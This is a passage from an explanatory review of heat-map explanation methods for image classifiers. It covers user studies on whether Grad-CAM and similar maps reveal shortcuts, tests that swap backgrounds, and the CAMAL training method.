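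The size of this problem is uncertain. The ideal map is mostly blank, and shared blank areas can raise the SSIM. The tag might also slightly change a normal network's class score without changing the label, in which case some heat on the tag would be correct.

To imitate a user who doesn't know about the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of images without the signal. For images of hands, the maps from the normal and tag-reliant networks had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. They concluded that such maps do not reveal the shortcut. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But a user with one network has no normal network to compare it with, and a difference between two maps doesn't show what caused it.

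Another, simpler reason for the failure is that a faithful map cannot highlight a tag in an X-ray that has none. To find the shortcut, a user needs an image that contains it and a map for the class it predicts, and someone who has never thought of tags may not choose such an image. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for unknown shortcuts and argues that some explanations may detect them effectively. Whether explanations can detect these shortcuts may therefore depend partly on how we measure success.

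Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user has defined with examples. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

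| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the faulty network. The heat maps helped somewhat, since uninformed participants gave that network a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation. But a rating of 3 means they were undecided, which would not reliably prevent a hospital from using a faulty classifier.

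This seems to conflict with Ribeiro and colleagues' study, in which almost all the students mentioned the snow after seeing explanations. But those explanations came with wrong predictions, and nearly half the students had thought of the background before seeing any. A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray is also easier to overlook than a snowy background.

### Whether heat maps help people judge a network

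The Grad-CAM paper included two studies with crowd workers, both testing Guided Grad-CAM rather than plain Grad-CAM. In the first, 43 workers saw explanations of photographs containing two kinds of object and named the one each explanation was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. If they could choose only between the two objects, 61% is modestly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

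In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG and the less accurate AlexNet for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better network.

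However, the workers also mostly chose VGG when the pictures came from guided backpropagation, a method that failed Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 test with random weights. VGG's pictures may just have looked cleaner. The study doesn't show that workers would have noticed if the more accurate network had relied on a shortcut.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, gave people a more practical task. They showed 320 participants a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. One kind was a map from a separate network that highlights whatever stands out in a photograph, without using the classifier. Another was extremal perturbation, which searches for a small area that keeps the class probability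 high. The table shows how often participants were right on photographs from ImageNet and of 120 dog breeds.

| Explanation shown | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference and did about as well as a map that contained no information about the classifier. Similar training photographs helped more on ImageNet, and 11 AI experts also found the photographs more useful than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the training photographs made people significantly worse at the task, while the small drop with Grad-CAM was not significant.

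The test was also deliberately difficult. A third of its photographs were correctly labelled, a third were mislabelled through ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial images. Always answering "wrong" would therefore have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dog breeds.

The results were better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. The map made without the classifier also beat the rule, so the maps may have helped mainly by directing people to the object. On dog breeds, people did worse than the rule, with or without heat maps. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the pointing game and two other measures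 of overlap with the object poorly predicted how much a map helped people.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited nearly 1,000 participants to test Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and had to pick the correct prediction. The class names were hidden so that participants could not answer from their own knowledge. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These headline figures are not specific to Grad-CAM.

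*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. This applies to the confidence ratings, but much less to the choice between four predictions, which has a right answer. Participants in the HIVE study still preferred a network with explanations, and wanted one without them to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch. Explanations can therefore make people trust a network without helping them judge it.

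These tasks all differ somewhat from finding a shortcut. A classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow will be right about most wolves. A user who sees the map highlight the snow and says that a correct label is wrong would fail Nguyen and colleagues' test, even though the user is right to suspect the network. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Fel and colleagues that comes closer. Participants first saw examples of a network's predictions with explanations, then predicted its answers for new photographs without explanations. Someone who had learned that the network uses snow could predict that it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

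### Where the evidence is and what it is

A heat map shows a position, but several features can share that position. When Grad-CAM highlighted faces in the doctor and nurse photographs, the network could have been responding to hair, skin, make-up or expression. At a cell over the face, one feature map might add 5 to the "nurse" score for long hair and another might add 1 for a smile. In a different network, the smile might add 5 and the hair 1, but the class activation maps for both networks would show 6 at that cell.

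Covering the whole region also doesn't show whether a network relies mainly on long hair or on a smile. The table gives invented "nurse" scores for one network of each kind.

| Photograph | Network that relies on hair | Network that relies on a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 6 |
| Face and hair covered | 0 | 0 |
| Hair shortened | 1 | 5 |
| Smile removed | 5 | 1 |

Only the last two changes distinguish the networks. A heat map can suggest which region to edit, but we have to think of the possible features ourselves. We could also look at the feature maps' individual contributions before adding them up, and use Network Dissection to name the feature maps.

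Some shortcuts, such as sharpness and contrast, have no position in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for them in four collections of real chest X-rays by checking whether networks built to detect a particular property could separate the COVID-19 images from the others. In COVIDx, an early public collection, sharpness and contrast were enough to do this better than chance. The three collections curated by medical professionals did not have these shortcuts.

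Sharpness affects the whole X-ray, but a heat map can only show locations. If the network measures sharpness at the edges of the lungs, a faithful map will highlight the lungs and look medically sensible. The same problem arises with the make of scanner, and Badgeley and colleagues found in 2019 that a network was using it to detect hip fractures. In such cases we have to compare the groups of images or change the property itself, for example by blurring every X-ray to the same degree.

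DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse, to find out what changed as well as where. The generator altered the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed letters and changed the brightness at the image borders. The classifier usually changed its answer for the altered X-rays, so the changes together included most of what mattered to it. The separate test with swapped letters was still necessary because this result didn't show which changes mattered.

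### Putting the object on a new background

If we suspect that the network relies on the background, we can test this directly with a segmentation mask. We cut out the animal, place it on a different background and run the classifier again. Suppose we do this for a wolf and a husky, and record the wolf score minus the husky score, so that a positive number means the network classifies the image as a wolf.

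| Animal | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 5 | 1 |
| Husky | 2 | −2 |

In this invented example, replacing snow with grass lowers the difference by 4 for either animal, while replacing the wolf with the husky lowers it by 3. The network uses both the animal and the background, but it relies more on the background. These numbers measure dependence rather than contribution, and calculating them doesn't require a heat map.

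Cutting and pasting can also change the score, because it leaves unnatural edges and mismatched light. To control for this, we should also paste the husky onto snow from another photograph and compare the two pasted versions. If both have the same kind of edge, a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the snow. A poor mask can spoil the test by leaving a rim of the original snow around the animal.

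The choice of new background also helps identify what the network responds to. With Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier, replacing the snow with grass would show that the background mattered, while a pale beach would help show whether the network relied on snow in particular.

Networks rely on backgrounds often enough to justify routine tests. Adebayo and colleagues cite *Noise or Signal*, a 2020 study by Xiao and colleagues, as evidence that networks easily base their predictions on backgrounds. The waterbird classifier described earlier is an extreme case, because the background was a perfect predictor in its training photographs.

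A more drastic use of masks is to remove the background before training. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used a U-Net to outline the lungs before a second network classified the X-ray. The heat maps then agreed with areas that radiologists had considered important, but they still found signs of bias from the databases. A mask that removes letters in the corners still leaves differences in sharpness or contrast inside the lungs.

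### Training the heat map to stay on the object

Masks can also be part of training. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, add a term to the training objective that rewards a network if its Grad-CAM map for the correct class lies on the object:

loss = classification loss + λ × average over photographs of (β − α)

Here α is the average heat inside the object's mask, β is the average heat outside it, and λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the reward. Each map's values range from 0 to 1. If the average heat is 0.3 inside the mask and 0.7 outside it, the added term is 0.4. If the map is 1 everywhere inside the mask and 0 everywhere outside it, the term reaches its minimum of −1.

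This objective rewards heat on the whole object, even if its head is enough to recognize it. Hundal and colleagues defend this by arguing that a network is more reliable if it uses the entire object. A map that fits the mask is not in itself evidence for this claim about how networks should work.

Computing Grad-CAM maps one photograph at a time at every training step would be slow, so CAMAL adds up the class scores of all the photographs in a batch and computes the gradients in a single backward pass. Each score depends only on its own photograph's feature maps, so this gives the same gradients as computing them separately. Training still took up to 73% longer, depending on the network and the images, but CAMAL doesn't slow down the finished network.

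Hundal and colleagues tested six networks on three image collections: breast ultrasounds, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flower. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with an approach that guides the network's map towards a heat map from CLIP. The table shows, for three of the networks on the pet breeds, the IoU of the maps with the object masks and the classification accuracy. CAMAL's figures come from the comparison with ordinary training.

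| Network | IoU, ordinary | IoU, CLIP-guided | IoU, CAMAL | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CLIP-guided | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.8% | 2.5% | 67.2% | 73.9% | 73.1% | 78.2% |
| ViT | 7.9% | 3.2% | 79.9% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| Swin | 8.9% | 5.1% | 73.4% | 89.4% | 91.5% | 90.8% |

CAMAL greatly increased the overlap in every case. Its average accuracy was higher than ordinary training's in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and collection, but higher than the CLIP-guided approach's in only nine. Since the CLIP-guided maps hardly overlapped the objects, better overlap cannot be the main reason for the accuracy. Hundal and colleagues also conclude that the main benefit may be better maps rather than better network performance.

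The improvement of over 35% in faithfulness that the CAMAL paper reports is relative to CLIP-guided training. CAMAL's deletion score, where lower is better, was 39% lower, and its insertion score was 35.3% higher. Compared with ordinary training, the two scores improved by only 13.6% and 6.4%.

These tests also compare different networks as well as different maps, so CAMAL's network might lose confidence faster because its map is better or because it is more sensitive to blacked-out objects. Using the same object masks to black out the photographs for both networks would help separate these explanations. If the ordinary network lost confidence just as fast, it may have relied on the object all along, even though its map didn't show it.

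A network can still rely on the wrong thing after its map is corrected, because training can lower the added term without changing what determines the answer. Suppose a training photograph of a wolf in the snow gives the maps from the earlier example, with the animal in the top left cell. The network then learns another feature map that responds to any animal and adds 20 to that cell for both classes.

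| Network | Wolf map | Husky map | Wolf score minus husky score | β − α for the rescaled wolf map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 0; 4, 4) | (4, 0; 2, 2) | 2 | 0.17 |
| After | (22, 0; 4, 4) | (24, 0; 2, 2) | 2 | −0.88 |

The wolf map now looks almost perfect, but the network still outputs "wolf" only because of the snow, since the animal itself still favours "husky" by 2. Information about the snow could also reach the cells over the animal through their receptive fields, or through attention in a transformer. Heo, Joo and Moon used a similar extra term to make heat maps misleading on purpose.

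CAMAL's better deletion and insertion scores are some evidence that its training changed what the networks rely on, and not just their heat maps. But accuracy was measured on other photographs from the same collections, where a background that predicted the label during training would probably still predict it. A more direct test would be to plant a shortcut in the backgrounds of the training photographs, train one network with CAMAL and another without it, and then test both with the objects on new backgrounds. If only CAMAL's network kept its accuracy, the training would have reduced its reliance on the shortcut.

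To fix the doctor and nurse classifier, Selvaraju and colleagues changed the training photographs instead of the map. They included more female doctors and male nurses, which made gender a weaker predictor of the label, so using it improved the network's accuracy less during training. This approach requires knowing what the shortcut is, whereas CAMAL requires only the object's location. But CAMAL's masks cannot help when the shortcut is inside the object, and a mask of the whole person in the doctor and nurse photographs would have included the face and hair.
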